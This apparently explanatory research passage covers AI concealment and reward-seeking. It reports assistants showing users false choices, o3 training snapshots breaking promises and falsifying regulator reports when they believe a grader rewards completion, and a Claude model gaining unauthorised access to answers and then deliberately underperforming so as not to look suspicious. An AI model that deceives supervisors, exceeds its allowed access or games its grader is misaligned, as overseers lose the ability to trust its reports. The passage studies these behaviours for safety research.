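The assistant interferes here because it knows something the user doesn't and has no other way to communicate it. If the assistant has no private information, or can send messages freely, there is always an equally good solution in which it hides nothing. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues think interference will matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

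They also describe two other reasons to interfere. The first is that less information can make a decision easier. Suppose one of two command options is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better, leaving that option with an expected value of 4. If the user follows the choice formula with $\beta = 1$, the average result is $4\sigma(4)$, about 3.93, with the summary and $0.5\,\sigma(1) + 3.5\,\sigma(7)$, about 3.86, with the full page. The full page does worse because the user often picks the wrong option when the difference is only 1.

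The second, more troubling reason is that an assistant may show the user a false choice to learn what they prefer. For example, it could present two similar computers as if one had a graphics processor, watch which the user picks, and use that choice in later decisions. This can be the best policy if the user simply picks whatever looks best at the time, but it is unnecessary if the user can tell the assistant what they want.

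In a companion to the hidden installation error example, the best assistant reveals its errors instead of hiding them. Logging is off on a remote machine, and the assistant can turn it on before trying to install CUDA. The installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user should do nothing and get 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. In Example A, the agent's reward depended on how the log looked to an evaluator, not on what the user could do with the information.

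Concealment alone is therefore poor evidence of misalignment. It helps if it leads people to make better decisions by their own values, which an observer can't determine just by seeing that a list leaves items out. However, the results describe what an assistant with the right goals would do, and developers can't assume that a trained agent has those goals. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could tell users when they are hiding something and let them override it. A list marked "four incompatible versions hidden" would keep the benefit of the filter, and Li and colleagues' monitor probably wouldn't flag it.

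### Honesty that depends on the grader

An agent may behave honestly in training because it believes its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

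They trained two copies of each snapshot on generated documents, such as articles and memos. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

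| Snapshot | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was much more sensitive to the documents about its grader. Before reading any of them, it already broke the promise about as often as the copy that was told the grader rewards completion. The copy that was told the grader rewards honesty broke it less often, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator, the difference between the two copies was again small early in training and large late in training.

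The same pattern appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four snapshots and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents instead described a conflict between two of those other three. But the increase was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later snapshots absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none adequately explains the results.

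An agent can engage in deceptive inflation without having beliefs about its evaluator, but this experiment shows that such beliefs can affect how honestly a model behaves, and that their influence can grow during training. The documents changed only what the model believed the grader rewards, not how much the grader can see, so the experiment doesn't establish that a grader's limited view causes dishonesty. The snapshots are also not the o3 model that OpenAI released.

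### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from developers' *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". For Claude Opus 4.8, a tool that reads the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

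An agent can be aware of a grader without overstating its work, so the 5% is not a rate of false reports. Højmark and colleagues present both findings as evidence of reward-seeking and do not attribute them to evaluators' limited view. To measure how often agents overstate their work, developers would have to compare the agents' reports with records of what they did, as Li and colleagues did with the source statements in SearchQA. To find out whether a limited view causes overstatement, they would also have to train otherwise identical agents with evaluators who see different amounts of those records.
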